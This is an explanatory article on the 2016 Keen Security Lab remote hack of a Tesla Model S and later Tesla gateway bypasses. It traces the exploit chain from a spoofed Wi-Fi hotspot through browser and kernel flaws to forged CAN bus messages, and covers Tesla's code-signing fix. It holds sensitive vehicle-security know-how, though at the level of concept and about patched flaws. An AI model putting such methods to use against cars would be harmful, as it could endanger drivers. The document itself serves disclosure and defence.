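# The 2016 remote hack of the Tesla Model S by Tencent's Keen Security Lab

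## What did Keen Lab show in September 2016?

On 19 September 2016 Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese internet company Tencent, announced that it could take control of parts of a Tesla Model S without touching the car. The Model S is an electric saloon with a large central touchscreen that includes a web browser. The lab published a short blog post, Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Car Hacking Research* (2016), with an eight-minute video. The researchers wrote that they had found multiple security flaws after several months of work on Tesla cars, and that the attack worked in both parking and driving mode. The car was unmodified and ran the latest firmware, the permanent software in its computers. The researchers published no technical details, but they had already given them all to Tesla privately, and Tesla's security team had confirmed the flaws.

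### What the video shows

With the car parked, the researchers opened the sunroof, moved a seat, switched on the turn signals, unlocked the doors and took over the displays, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Researchers Remotely Hack Tesla Model S*. They did this from a nearby laptop, without a key. The touchscreen and the instrument display behind the steering wheel showed the lab's logo, and Meier, in *Hackers Take Control of a Tesla Model S* (2016), adds that the screens then froze. With the car moving, the researchers ran the windscreen wipers, folded in the side mirrors, opened the boot and finally applied the brakes.

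Two cars appear in the video. According to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers manage to hack Tesla brakes remotely* (2016), the researchers controlled the sunroof, turn signals and seats of a Model S P85, and the door locks, touchscreen, wipers and mirrors of a 75D. The braking test also used the 75D, which belonged to the lab's director. According to The Register's *Hackers hijack Tesla Model S from afar, while the cars are moving* (2016), it was moving slowly through a car park when it stopped very suddenly. The researchers did not brake a car at motorway speed, and no press account mentions them controlling steering or acceleration.

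The distance of 12 miles (20 kilometres) reported in headlines comes from the braking test alone. The researchers did much of their work in sight of the cars, then telephoned a colleague in an office 12 miles away, who applied the brakes remotely, according to Car Throttle's *These Guys Managed To Hack A Tesla Despite Being 12 Miles Away*. The figure is therefore the distance between the colleague and the car, not the range of a radio. Tesla said the attack required the car to be near a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot and connected to it while the car's web browser was in use.

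Those two facts looked contradictory at the time. Craig Young, a researcher at the security firm Tripwire, told SecurityWeek that standard Wi-Fi reaches 300 metres at most. He wondered whether the attackers had kept access to the car after it left the hotspot, but thought it more likely that they had used the mobile phone network.

The lab's fuller account, published in 2017, resolves most of the puzzle. In *Free-Fall*, Nie, Liu and Du explain that they used the hotspot to load their own web page in the car's browser. The page gave them a remote command line on the computer behind the touchscreen. A remote command line normally works from any distance while the connection lasts, which may explain how their colleague could work from the office. This is an inference, because they do not describe the connection their colleague used. They also believed that a phishing link or a mistyped web address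 could bring a car to their page over the mobile network, without a hotspot.

Nie and colleagues report testing the flaws on software version 7.1, using build 2.28.60 on a P85 and build 2.32.23 on what they call a P75. The press reported a 75D instead of a P75, but the two names probably refer to the same car. The lab wrote in its blog post that it had verified the attack on several varieties of the Model S and that it was reasonable to assume other Tesla models had the same weakness.

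### The lab and its team

Keen Security Lab, also known as KeenLab or KeenTeam, is based in Shanghai. It began researching connected cars in 2015, according to Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). The Register credits the demonstration to senior researchers Sen Nie, Ling Liu and Wen Lu and director Samuel Lv. Nie and Liu wrote the 2017 paper with a colleague, Yuefeng Du.

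The group followed what security researchers call responsible disclosure. They reported the flaws to Tesla privately and withheld the details until a fix was available. Tesla accepted such reports through a "bug bounty" programme, which pays outsiders for flaws they find. It had opened the programme in June 2015 with a maximum payment of $1,000 per flaw and raised the maximum to $10,000 that August.

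### The computers inside a Model S

A modern car can contain 60 to 100 electronic control units, or ECUs, according to *Hands-On Interactive Car Hacking* (2017), a course outline from the computer security conference ACSAC. An ECU is a small computer that runs one part of the car, such as the brakes or the doors. ECUs exchange short messages over a network called the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus. Each message goes to every ECU on the same stretch of the bus. For example, ECUs unrelated to the speedometer also receive the car's current speed, and some of them disable risky functions when it is high. That is why the boot of a Model S normally stays shut at speed, even if someone sends the command to open it.

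Engineers designed the CAN bus for closed wiring inside a vehicle, and a basic CAN message carries no proof of who sent it. Anyone who can send messages of their choice on the bus can therefore impersonate one ECU to another. Much of a car's security depends on limiting who can send those messages.

The Model S has a second network in front of the CAN bus. It uses Ethernet, the ordinary cabling of office computers, and a diagram in the slides for Tencent Keen Security Lab's 2017 talk, *Free-Fall*, shows three machines connected to it. The central display computer, which sits behind the touchscreen, runs Linux and the web browser. The instrument cluster shows the driver the speed and any warnings. The gateway connects the Ethernet to the CAN bus and its ECUs, and is the display computer's only way onto the CAN bus. When the researchers took the display unit apart, they found the gateway in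 the same box, but it is a separate computer with its own processor and firmware.

The car needs a gateway because its display computer is exposed to the internet but must also communicate with the rest of the car. The computer loads web pages from anywhere, and browsers are large programs in which people keep finding flaws. Drivers also use its touchscreen to operate many of the car's functions. According to Andy Greenberg's article for Wired (2016), the gateway lets only certain commands through from the touchscreen side to the driving components, so an intruder who has taken over the display computer should still be unable to work the brakes.

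Young thought the compromise was a poor one and told SecurityWeek that a car's browser should ideally be completely isolated from its physical controls. But new firmware for the ECUs arrives wirelessly and passes through the display computer and the gateway. If Tesla had cut that path, it would have had to call cars into a workshop to repair those units. An attacker could use the same path to deliver their own firmware, though, unless something checked where the firmware came from. Keen Lab's researchers got past the gateway by replacing its software with their own version.

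### Two hacks of 2015

Remote attacks on cars were already familiar when the video appeared. In the summer of 2015, the American researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek wirelessly took control of a Jeep Cherokee travelling at high speed, and Wired published a video of it. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to correct the software. The figure also appears in many reports on the Tesla hack, including Fortune's *Tesla Fixes Security Bugs After Claims of Model S ‘White Hat’ Hack* (2016). Miller and Valasek had reached the Jeep's CAN bus, so Keen Lab was not the first to get from a wireless connection to the controls of a moving car.

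The second hack of that summer targeted the Model S itself. Kevin Mahaffey, co-founder of the security firm Lookout, and Marc Rogers of the web company CloudFlare spent about a year on the car and found six flaws. They first plugged a laptop into the Ethernet cable inside the car and installed a back door, a hidden program that let them in again later. They could then lock and unlock the car, open the boot and control the screens remotely. Below five miles per hour, they could also apply the handbrake and stop the car. The Los Angeles Times' *Researchers hack a Tesla Model S, bring car to stop* (2015) reported that at higher speeds the car shut down its motor and left the driver in control of steering and brakes.

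Some of what the two teams did to a Model S looks similar on video, including a sudden stop at low speed. Keen Lab's researchers attacked the car without touching it, whereas Mahaffey and Rogers needed a cable and time alone with the car, and a thief with that access has simpler options.

Keen Lab also seems to have got further into the car than Mahaffey and Rogers did in 2015. Keen Lab got past the gateway. Mahaffey publicly praised Tesla for isolating the entertainment system from the vehicle network, which suggests that he and Rogers did not get past the gateway and worked with the requests it allowed.

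### Was it the first remote attack of its kind?

In its blog post, the lab called its work, "as far as we know", "the first case of remote attack which compromises CAN Bus" on Tesla cars, and the 2017 paper repeats the claim. The claim has to be limited to Teslas to exclude the Jeep, and it has to specify the CAN bus because somebody had already controlled a moving Tesla from a distance.

In July 2014, at a security conference in Beijing, staff of the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 showed that they could work the door locks, headlights, wipers, sunroof and horn of a moving Model S, TechSpot reported at the time. The firm did not publish its method. Press reports pointed to the six-digit code that protected Tesla's mobile app, and Electrek's *Tesla target of Chinese hacking contest* noted that an owner could operate the locks, horn, headlights and sunroof from the app. Someone who broke into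 the app could give the car only the commands its owner could give. If Qihoo 360 got in that way, it never controlled the CAN bus, and Keen Lab's statement is still correct. The question stays slightly open because Electrek did not list the wipers among the app's functions and the method was never published.

Mahaffey and Rogers are also nearly a counterexample. The abstract of their talk at the hacking conference DEF CON, preserved as InfoconDB's *How to Hack a Tesla Model S*, promised flaws that would let the audience hack the car "both locally and remotely". They had found two weaknesses in the car's browser that might have allowed a remote attack, but Teslarati reports that they did not exploit them, and Tesla fixed both. They demonstrated remote control only after first connecting to the car by cable.

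The word "remote" is also disputable. Tesla told SecurityWeek that the attack was not "fully" remote because it needed a hotspot close to the car. Keen Lab's post had defined the term as control without physical contact. By that definition, the claim to be first holds against every earlier Tesla hack described here, with a small reservation about Qihoo 360. Electrek's *First Tesla Model S remotely controlled by hackers* (2016) took much the same view the day after the post. It said that others had already opened the sunroof through the app, but that working the brakes with no physical connection "might very well be a first".

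### Timeline

No source gives the exact day Keen Lab privately reported its findings to Tesla. Greenberg, writing in late September, dated the report to "earlier this month". Tesla said it sent out its fix within ten days of receiving the report, and Electrek noticed a new build of version 7.1 going out to cars shortly before the video appeared. If that build contained the fix, Tesla received the report no earlier than about 8 September.

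It is also a little unclear how many cars had received the update by 19 September. The lab wrote in its post that it was still coordinating with Tesla on the fixes, but it also urged owners to install the latest version to make sure they had the fixes. A day later, Tesla described the update as already deployed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2016, day unknown | Keen Lab reports the flaws privately to Tesla. |
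| Within ten days of the report | Tesla sends version 7.1, build 2.36.31, to its cars by wireless connection. |
| 19 September 2016 | Keen Lab publishes the blog post and the video. |
| 20 September 2016 | Tesla confirms the flaws and the update in a statement to the press, and calls the risk to customers very low. |
| The following week | Wired publishes Greenberg's article, with an outline of the attack from the researchers and an interview with Tesla's chief technical officer, JB Straubel, about the new requirement for digital signatures on firmware. |
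| Late 2016 | The lab describes the inner workings of the gateway in a talk at the ZeroNights security conference. |
| 27 July 2017 | The lab presents the whole attack at the Black Hat security conference, a date that InfoconDB's *Free-Fall* (2017) records, and sets it out in the accompanying paper. |

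## How did the attack get from a Wi-Fi hotspot to the brakes?

The researchers used an exploit chain, a series of flaws in which exploiting each one gives the access needed to exploit the next. They began with a web page in the car's browser, took over the central display computer, replaced the gateway's firmware and then sent their own messages on the CAN bus. Most of the details below come from the 2017 paper and slides by Nie and colleagues. Tesla has since repaired the flaws.

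### The hotspot

Nie and colleagues found the flaws in the browser first, then looked for a way to make a car load their web page without touching the car. They could use Wi-Fi, because a Tesla, like a phone, saves certain networks and rejoins them automatically.

Keen's researchers considered two networks. One was called "Tesla Service", and every Tesla's software contained its name and password, but the researchers found that cars did not join it automatically in normal use. Weinmann and Schmotzle (2020) report in *TBONE* that recent Model S and Model X cars did join it by default. Tesla may have changed the setting in between.

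The other network, "Tesla Guest", was the one Tesla offered customers at its body shops and Supercharger stations, and many cars had saved its details. Greenberg reports that the guest networks commonly shared one password, which the researchers found on the web. They set up a hotspot with the same name and password, and a car in range that had used the real network would join theirs.

Keen's researchers say they ran the Wi-Fi hotspot themselves, although Sophos News' *Hackers take over Tesla Model S while car is moving* (2016) reported that they first had to compromise a nearby one. The article also mentions that a researcher in the video searches the car's map for the nearest charging station, one of the places where Tesla ran its guest network.

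Whoever runs a hotspot can redirect its traffic, and the researchers used this to send the browser's requests to their own page. They said the driver did not have to type an address, because the browser automatically reloaded its current page and would fetch theirs instead. Tesla disputed that the attack worked without any action by the driver. According to *Tesla Gateway ECU Vulnerability*, an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, the browser "must be launched or already running from a previous launch".

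The evidence for a route over the mobile network is weaker. In the paper's abstract, the team lists it beside Wi-Fi as proven, but in the body they only call it possible, given enough prepared web domains, and describe no test. Such an attack could have been launched from any distance, but the attackers would have had to wait for a driver to follow a bad link or mistype a web address.

### The browser

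At this point the researchers had a page open in the car's browser, which is normally harmless. Most web pages contain small programs written in JavaScript, and browsers are built to run them without giving them access to the rest of the computer.

The car's browser used an old version of WebKit, the engine that Apple's Safari also uses. The browser reported its version to every website it visited, so the researchers knew roughly which engine they faced. Nie and colleagues note in their slides that Tesla had patched all the widely used flaws and all those their team had reported in 2015. But the engine was still years out of date, and patching flaws one by one leaves open any that are missed. Mahaffey and Rogers had met the same problem in 2015, when a four-year-old WebKit flaw was one of their ways in, according to Silicon Republic's *Tesla Model S is the latest vehicle that can be hijacked*.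 The browser still reported the same WebKit version in 2017 and a newer one only in 2018, according to a later Keen Security Lab talk, *How we Remotely Compromised the Gateway, BCM, and Autopilot ECUs*.

The team combined two flaws in how the browser engine handled memory. One was in the function that sorts a list. A web page can supply its own rule for comparing two items, and the engine ran that rule during the sort. If the rule changed the length of the list, the engine moved the list elsewhere in memory but then wrote the sorted items back to the old location. By controlling what was stored there, the researchers could find where the browser kept a given object and make it release memory it was still using.

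The other flaw appeared when the engine copied a certain kind of page element. It treated a 52-byte object as a larger kind that was 124 bytes long, and so read the neighbouring data as part of the object. With some preparation, this let the page read the browser's memory. The lab's team had discovered this flaw years before, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2011-3928. OpenCVE's *CVE-2011-3928* (2012) shows that the number was reserved in October 2011 and the entry was published in January 2012, more than four and a half years before the lab used the flaw on Tesla. INCIBE's *CVE-2011-3928* (2012), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists versions of Chrome before 16.0.912.77 and of Safari before 5.1.4 as vulnerable.

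Together, the two flaws let the page read and change the browser's memory. The researchers replaced the compiled code of a JavaScript function with their own code, then called the function. They had no debugging tools for the car's browser and no copy of the program to study, which they say made a reliable exploit difficult to develop. The working exploit gave them a stable remote command line on the central display computer.

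### The sandbox and the kernel

The command line had only the browser's permissions, and the browser ran under an account with few rights. AppArmor, a Linux security feature, further restricted what its programs could do, and a firewall let the browser reach the internet but blocked almost all connections to the other computers in the car. Nie and colleagues write that an attacker who got this far could do "almost nothing" without a second flaw.

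The second flaw was in the kernel, the core part of Linux that enforces such restrictions on every program. The display computer ran kernel version 2.6.36, which had almost none of the protections that make kernel flaws hard to exploit.

When a program calls the kernel to copy data, it passes a memory address. The kernel has to check that this address belongs to the program, not the kernel. On some ARM processors, the type used in most phones and in the Tesla's display computer, two of the kernel's copying functions omitted this check, so a program could pass one of the kernel's own addresses and make the kernel read or overwrite its own memory.

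This flaw, CVE-2013-6282, was also already public. INCIBE's *CVE-2013-6282* (2013) gives its publication date as 20 November 2013 and says that attackers had used it against Android devices in the previous two months. GCVE (2013), another database of flaws, says it became public on 2 October 2012, almost four years before the Tesla hack. Linux had fixed it in version 3.5.5. Nie and colleagues write that they were "shocked" to find it still in the car.

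The Keen researchers used it to turn off AppArmor and become root, the Linux user with unrestricted rights. They then had complete control of the display computer and could contact the other machines on the car's Ethernet.

### The other computers

Three of those machines interested the researchers: the instrument cluster, a unit they call Parrot, and the gateway. The display computer could log in to the instrument cluster as root without a password, apparently because it already held the right digital key. Parrot had an open login service that required no password.

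An attacker who broke into the instrument cluster could also take over the display computer. Tesla's servers sent the display computer a new random login token every 24 hours, which should have made a stolen token useless within a day. But the display computer left a readable copy on the cluster, where the attacker could collect the current token. Tesla later blocked logins from the cluster.

The gateway was better protected. Its text login stayed off until someone sent a particular diagnostic command, and then required a password. The researchers found the command by analysing a Tesla program for diagnosing the gateway. The password never changed and was stored in the gateway's firmware, where they could read it.

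Mahaffey (2015), in *3 Best Practices for Building Secure Connected Cars*, had described much the same weakness a year earlier. He and Rogers had taken over the infotainment system by breaking into one computer and using it to reach the next, and he urged carmakers to secure each machine separately. Tesla was releasing an update that week to improve this, but Keen Lab evidently still found easy routes between the machines in 2016. Mahaffey and Rogers had not got past the gateway, but Mahaffey wrote that they had not studied its security closely and would welcome further work on it.

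### The gateway's firmware

The gateway login gave the researchers a command line, but to send any message they wanted on the CAN bus, they changed the gateway's software. They did this through the normal update system, which *Reverse Engineering Tesla Hardware* (Tierney, 2020) later examined in an independent teardown.

The gateway keeps its update files on a memory card. The card had no protection, and it held a detailed log of a complete update, which helped the researchers work out the procedure. In a normal update, the display computer copies a package of new firmware for the ECUs and the gateway to the card, along with the updater, a program that installs the firmware. The gateway checks the updater's format and checksum, then restarts itself and runs the updater. The updater verifies the package's checksum, unpacks the package and sends each piece of firmware to the right ECU.

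None of these checks established who had made the files. A checksum is a number computed from a file to detect accidental damage. For example, a file might contain the numbers 4, 7 and 9, followed by their sum, 20. The receiver adds up the numbers and accepts the file if the result matches the recorded sum. Anyone can change the numbers and record the new sum, and the receiver will still accept the file.

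| What happened to the file | Numbers | Recorded sum | Actual sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4, 7, 9 | 20 | 20 | Accepted |
| An accident changed the 7 to an 8 | 4, 8, 9 | 20 | 21 | Rejected |
| An attacker changed the 7 to an 8 and recomputed the sum | 4, 8, 9 | 21 | 21 | Accepted |
| An attacker changed the 7 to an 8 and the 9 to an 8 | 4, 8, 8 | 20 | 20 | Accepted |

Tesla used CRC-32, a checksum based on more complex arithmetic than a simple sum. It misses only about one in four billion cases of random damage. But the method is public and involves no secret, so an attacker can do the same calculation as Tesla. Nie and colleagues describe both tricks in the table: recomputing the checksum after a change, and making a compensating change elsewhere so that the old checksum still matches. They could also modify the updater, which had no stronger protection, so that it skipped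 its checks on the package.

CISA calls the weakness a "firmware validation flaw". The usual remedy is code signing, which Tesla introduced in its response.

The researchers put a back door in the gateway's firmware that let them send any message on the CAN bus, even with the car running. They also altered the checksum recorded in the instrument cluster's firmware to a conspicuous value, to prove that they could change other units' software. These changes survived a restart because they were in stored firmware.

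The updater performs several safety checks before it installs anything, and it switches off the battery and certain relays during part of the update. This suggests that the car has to be parked while someone replaces its firmware. If so, an attacker would have had to prepare the car while it was parked and could have interfered with its driving only afterwards. Nie and colleagues do not say in what order they carried out these steps in the demonstration.

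### The speed check on the CAN bus

The researchers could control some functions even with Tesla's original gateway firmware. The gateway converts certain Ethernet messages into CAN messages so that the touchscreen can control things such as the locks. The researchers could imitate these messages from the display computer to lock or unlock the car and open the boot. This method reached only some parts of the CAN bus and did not always work.

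The gateway also had a diagnostic function that could send any message to any part of the bus, except in driving mode. A second diagnostic function was always available. The researchers changed two bytes of the firmware so that a request for the second function ran the first one instead, even in driving mode.

Some ECUs still rejected risky commands, such as opening the boot, when the car was moving fast. Each of these ECUs ran this check itself, so the protection did not depend on the gateway blocking the command.

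The researchers needed the gateway to get around the ECUs' speed check. The CAN bus has several separate channels, and the gateway copies important messages between them according to a list in its firmware. The researchers changed an entry in this list so that the speed message no longer reached the ECUs under the identifier they expected. Without the speed message, the ECUs accepted the researchers' commands. Nie and colleagues write that they could then open the boot or disable the automatic door locks while the car was moving at very high speed.

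The ECUs involved evidently accepted commands when the speed reading was missing, though they could have been designed to refuse them. Perhaps the engineers had planned for a car at rest or in motion, but not for a gateway that did not pass on the speed.

### Stability control and power assistance

Although the researchers could send any message, they could not necessarily make every ECU do what they wanted. For the most safety-critical units, the paper describes the cruder method of stopping an ECU from doing its normal work.

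Workshops use a standard set of diagnostic commands called Unified Diagnostic Services to read fault codes from ECUs, reset them and install new firmware. An ECU in programming mode may stop sending its usual messages and answering others, which is reasonable in a workshop but could be dangerous on the road.

Some privileged commands require the tool to unlock the ECU first. The ECU sends a number, which should be different each time, and the tool has to return the correct answer. The instrument cluster always sent the same number, so one correct answer worked every time. The researchers recorded an answer during a firmware update and used it to access the cluster's memory. They mention no such step for the stability control, where a request to enter programming mode was apparently enough.

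The researchers first put the electronic parking brake into a diagnostic mode, which had no harmful effect on braking or steering. They then put the Bosch stability-control unit, which helps keep the car from skidding, into programming mode at low speed. The unit stopped sending speed messages on its channel, so the instrument display no longer updated the speed, even when the car was going fast. A warning about the anti-lock brakes appeared, and the car lost power assistance for both steering and brakes.

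Without power assistance, a driver can still steer and brake but has to use more force. Nie and colleagues cautiously call this a potential safety issue. It could be serious for a driver who does not expect it, particularly in an emergency. Disabling the stability control made braking harder but would not by itself have stopped the car, so it does not explain the sudden stop in the video.

Nie and colleagues do not explain step by step how they produced that stop, but their paper contains a possible clue. It lists example commands for the seat, mirrors, boot and sunroof, along with one labelled "P_mode", the only command in the list from which they removed part of the message. If the label refers to Park, they may have stopped the car by engaging the parking brake. The parking brake stopped the car in Mahaffey and Rogers' 2015 test, which was at low speed, as was Keen Lab's braking test.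 Nie and colleagues do not confirm that they used the parking brake, and they could have sent the brakes another command.

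## What did Tesla change, and did the fix hold?

Tesla fixed the flaws with version 7.1, build 2.36.31, which it sent wirelessly to all Model S and Model X cars within ten days of the lab's report. CISA dates the update to 18 September 2016, the day before Keen Lab published its video, and lists all earlier versions as vulnerable if the browser was enabled. It advised owners who had not installed the update to stop using the browser.

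This attack needed every step of its exploit chain, so Tesla could have stopped it by fixing either the browser or the Linux kernel. Tesla fixed both and also introduced code signing, which was supposed to make the gateway accept new firmware only if it had a digital signature made with Tesla's secret key.

### Tesla's reasons

JB Straubel, the chief technical officer, explained the decision to Greenberg of Wired. "The browser vulnerability is not the real issue," he said. He was more worried that anyone who got deep enough into the car could rewrite the firmware of its driving components. Without signing, an attacker could again use each new flaw to reach those components.

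Straubel was right to expect more browser flaws, and Keen Lab found another within a year. But he understated what an intruder could do with the browser and kernel flaws alone. They were enough to unlock the doors and open the boot, and code signing does not prevent these actions.

Straubel also said that Tesla had been working on code signing for months and brought it forward because of the lab's report. This is Tesla's own account, but it is plausible. Tesla had to sign the firmware of many different ECUs and change both the gateway and the updater, which would have been a lot to design and test in ten days.

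Brown's *Chinese Hackers Seized Control of the Tesla Model S* quotes a Tesla statement promising the researchers a reward under its bug bounty programme. Straubel later confirmed the reward. Neither Greenberg nor Electrek's *Tesla releases more details on the Chinese hack and the subsequent fix* gives an amount.

### How code signing works

Tesla digitally signs a file with a secret key, and the car checks the signature with the matching public key. The public key cannot produce signatures, so an attacker who takes a car apart and copies the public key cannot use it to sign files.

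Nie and colleagues describe how Tesla added signature checks to its update procedure at two points:

1. The gateway checks the updater's signature, and switches to update mode and runs the updater only if the signature is valid.
2. The updater checks the signature on each ECU's firmware, one by one, and installs only firmware that passes.

Recomputing the checksum or making a compensating change had defeated the old check, but neither works against a signature. If an attacker changes the firmware, the old signature no longer matches, and only someone with Tesla's secret key can make a new one.

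According to Keen Security Lab's 2018 slides, the check on the updater uses SHA-512, which reduces a file to a 512-bit number called a hash, and a signature method called Ed25519. An attacker who changes the file can't compensate with a second change, because nobody knows a practical way to change a file without changing its SHA-512 hash.

The gateway and the updater check the ECU firmware because, as Nie and colleagues explain, the ECUs would have difficulty checking signatures themselves. This made it crucial to check the updater too, because a modified one could skip the firmware checks.

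### What came later

Nie and colleagues' paper, published ten months after the fix, describes the September update together with later improvements. Some of these can be dated. For example, the lab's 2017 slides show that Tesla built its new Linux kernel, version 4.4.35, on 3 March 2017.

| Change | When it reached cars |
|---|---|
| Patches for the browser and kernel flaws used in the attack | September 2016 |
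| Code signing for firmware | September 2016 |
| Patch for Dirty COW, another Linux kernel flaw | October 2016 or later, because the flaw became public that month |
| Linux kernel 4.4.35 | March 2017 or later |
| Stricter limits on the browser | By July 2017, exact date unknown |

The new kernel made the display computer harder to take over. The kernel could not normally read or run anything in the memory of ordinary programs, so attackers could no longer put their code in a program's memory and make the kernel run it. It also stopped the browser from reading the kernel's log, because the log can show where things are in the kernel's memory.

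The stricter browser limits worked in a similar way. An intruder in the browser could no longer look up the addresses of kernel functions or inspect other programs. Tesla also closed off the folders where an intruder could have saved and run their own program.

### Why other carmakers had not done it

Computers and phones had used code signing for years before Tesla adopted it. iPhones check signatures to block apps from outside Apple's store. According to Greenberg, code signing was missing from both the Jeep that Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek hacked in 2015 and a Chevrolet Impala that other researchers hacked in 2010.

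Miller told Greenberg that the Jeep attack might still have been possible with code signing, but "so much harder we probably wouldn't have bothered trying". Researchers and criminals both have limited time, so a defence can work by making an attack take too much effort.

Josh Corman, a founder of the security non-profit I Am the Cavalry, said that major carmakers had resisted recommendations to adopt code signing. A signature requirement would affect their many parts suppliers, as well as the dealers, independent mechanics and makers of aftermarket tools who work on their cars. Tesla had more control over its parts, suppliers and dealers, so it could adopt code signing more easily.

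### The 2017 bypass

Keen Security Lab announced in *New Car Hacking Research* (2017) that it had bypassed the new code signing protection and could again send any message on the CAN bus of a Tesla with the latest firmware. The researchers explained the method in a talk that InfoconDB's *Over-the-Air* (2018) dates to 9 August 2018.

Keen's researchers again entered through the browser, this time using a flaw that let a web page keep using memory the browser had already released. They then took over the display computer through a flaw in the software that manages memory for its graphics chip. The new kernel could not run code from a program's memory, so they assembled their attack from fragments of the kernel's own code.

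The researchers got past the gateway without forging a signature. They noted that Tesla seemed to have chosen the cryptographic constants carefully, and looked for mistakes in how the gateway handled the files.

The mistake involved the gateway's boot loader, the small program that runs first when the gateway starts. The boot loader looked on the memory card for a file with a particular name and, if the file's checksum was correct, ran it as the updater. It did not check signatures, even after Tesla introduced code signing.

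Tesla had put the signature check in the gateway's main software instead. This software checked the updater's signature and, if it was valid, gave the file the name that the boot loader looks for. To stop anyone skipping the check, the software refused direct requests to save a file under that name or rename a file to it.

However, the gateway's filter and file system treated file names differently. The researchers found a name that the filter accepted but the file system then changed into the forbidden name. This put their unsigned updater where the boot loader would find it, and they restarted the gateway to run it.

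Keen Lab's slides suggest that Tesla had left the boot loader alone because a failed update to it can leave a car unusable. The researchers also thought that a better boot loader would achieve little, because the gateway's chip could not check the boot loader itself and the rest of the gateway's software might have flaws too.

To demonstrate the attack, the researchers altered the Model X's built-in light show, in which the car moves its doors and flashes its lights to music. They changed the firmware of the ECUs that control the car's body, so their modified software had reached beyond the gateway. They also took over the Autopilot computer, which runs driver assistance, through a separate flaw that had existed for less than a month.

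The gateway flaw received the number CVE-2017-9983. Tesla fixed it within days, according to the slides, and sent out patches in July 2017. Keen Lab told owners to check that they had version 8.1 (17.26.0) or later, and said Tesla had reported that most active cars already had the patches.

Tesla also stopped cars from reverting to earlier software. Code signing alone does not prevent this, because old firmware still has a valid Tesla signature. Without a separate version check, an attacker could install old firmware and exploit its known flaws.

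### The 2023 bypass

By 2023, Tesla had fixed the flaw in the boot loader, at least on newer cars. Berard and Dehors (2023), in *Security of connected vehicles*, report that the boot loader of the Model 3's gateway checked the firmware's signature at every start and rejected older versions. The chip still had no built-in way to check the boot loader itself.

In March 2023, David Berard and Vincent Dehors of the security firm Synacktiv bypassed the signature check at Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for demonstrating previously unknown flaws. The mistake was again in the handling of files, as they explain in *Unlocking the Drive* (2023).

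The gateway fetched an update's files and checked their signatures, then installed them without checking again. The researchers made it fetch an update for the same ECU twice. The first copy had a valid signature, so the gateway scheduled it for installation. The second copy was the researchers' own and failed the check, but it had already replaced the first on the memory card. The gateway neither deleted it nor cancelled the installation.

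The gateway could update its own boot loader this way, so the researchers installed one without the signature check. They could then run their own firmware on the gateway and send any message on the CAN bus.

Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model 3 Gateway Firmware Signature Validation Bypass Vulnerability* (2023) lists the flaw as CVE-2023-32156 and notes that an attacker first needed control of the infotainment system, the Model 3's equivalent of the central display computer. On the second day of the contest, the researchers took over that system through Bluetooth. *Two Tesla Hacks Triumph at Pwn2Own Vancouver 2023* (Luo and Sembera, 2023) reports that they then combined the two attacks and sent CAN messages after about four minutes. Like Keen Lab in 2016 and 2017, they had gone from a wireless connection to the CAN bus.

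The four minutes exclude months of preparation. The team began work on the gateway in December 2022 and already knew Tesla's systems from the previous year's contest. Tesla had also given them two infotainment units and keys for full access to their test equipment. An attacker without that help would probably have needed longer.

At the 2022 contest, the team took over the infotainment system over Wi-Fi but did not replace the gateway's firmware, so the gateway still limited what they could do. They could open the boot, switch on the headlights and run the wipers because the gateway allowed those requests.

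Tesla fixed the 2023 flaw in version 2023.12. The gateway now deletes a file that fails the check and renames a file that passes. Tesla also began signing the list of files in an update.

### Results since 2023

Researchers have since reached the CAN bus without going through the gateway. In March 2024, Synacktiv reported a flaw in a Model 3 unit called VCSEC, which receives radio messages from the tyre-pressure sensors. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model 3 VCSEC Integer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) states that a nearby attacker could use the flaw to run code on the unit and send arbitrary CAN messages. Tesla fixed it in version 2024.14. Code signing on the gateway would not have stopped this attack, because VCSEC has its own connection to the CAN bus.

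At Pwn2Own Automotive in January 2025, contestants attacked Tesla's home charger, the Wall Connector, but not its cars. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025* (Childs, 2025) records four successful attacks on the charger in one day, two of them using only already known flaws. SecurityWeek's (2025) summary of the contest mentions Tesla only among the chargers.

One of those attacks exploited the weakness that Tesla had addressed in its cars after 2017. The charger accepted old firmware with a valid signature, so Synacktiv's researchers installed a version with known flaws. Tesla then added a version check, but *Exploiting the Tesla Wall Connector from its charge port connector* describes how Synacktiv got around it. The updater checked the version but the boot loader did not, a gap similar to the one in how the car's gateway checked signatures in 2017. Tesla has fixed this flaw as well.

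In January 2026, Synacktiv's researchers combined two flaws to take over a Tesla infotainment system through its USB port, winning $35,000 (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*). Childs does not mention the gateway or the CAN bus. The contest's second and third days had no Tesla entries.

The 2025 and 2026 contests therefore produced no new bypass of the car's gateway. This is only weak evidence that the gateway is now secure, because contestants choose their targets partly based on the prizes and rules, and few chose Tesla's cars. Berard and Dehors, who have broken into these cars several times, consider Tesla's security design robust and hope other manufacturers will reach the same level.

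## How serious was the hack, and how was it reported?

Tesla and Keen Lab agreed that the attack worked but disagreed about how easily it could happen to an ordinary driver, especially about what the driver had to do first.

### Tesla's case and Keen Lab's reply

In its statement to several news outlets, Tesla stressed that the attack required an open browser and a malicious hotspot nearby. "Our realistic estimate is that the risk to our customers was very low," the company told Autoblog (2016). It did not explain how it made the estimate.

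A week later, according to Greenberg, Tesla claimed more specifically that a driver would have to join the hotspot manually and then visit an infected website. Keen Lab's researchers maintained that neither step was necessary, and they argued the point on Twitter with Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Greenberg does not report what Musk wrote.

Tesla and Keen disagreed less than it seems. Samuel Lv, the lab's director, told Greenberg that the redirection to their page happened "when the browser is on", so both sides accepted that the browser had to be open. They also agreed that the Wi-Fi attack required a hotspot in range.

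The lab relied on cars rejoining the saved "Tesla Guest" network automatically. But in the 2017 paper, Nie and colleagues write only that a fake hotspot would make a remote hack "feasible", and they do not describe a test on a car whose driver did nothing. In the video, someone in the car searches for a charging station, and Ars Technica (2016) reported that the researchers broke in by intercepting that search, so the video does not show whether the hack works without user action.

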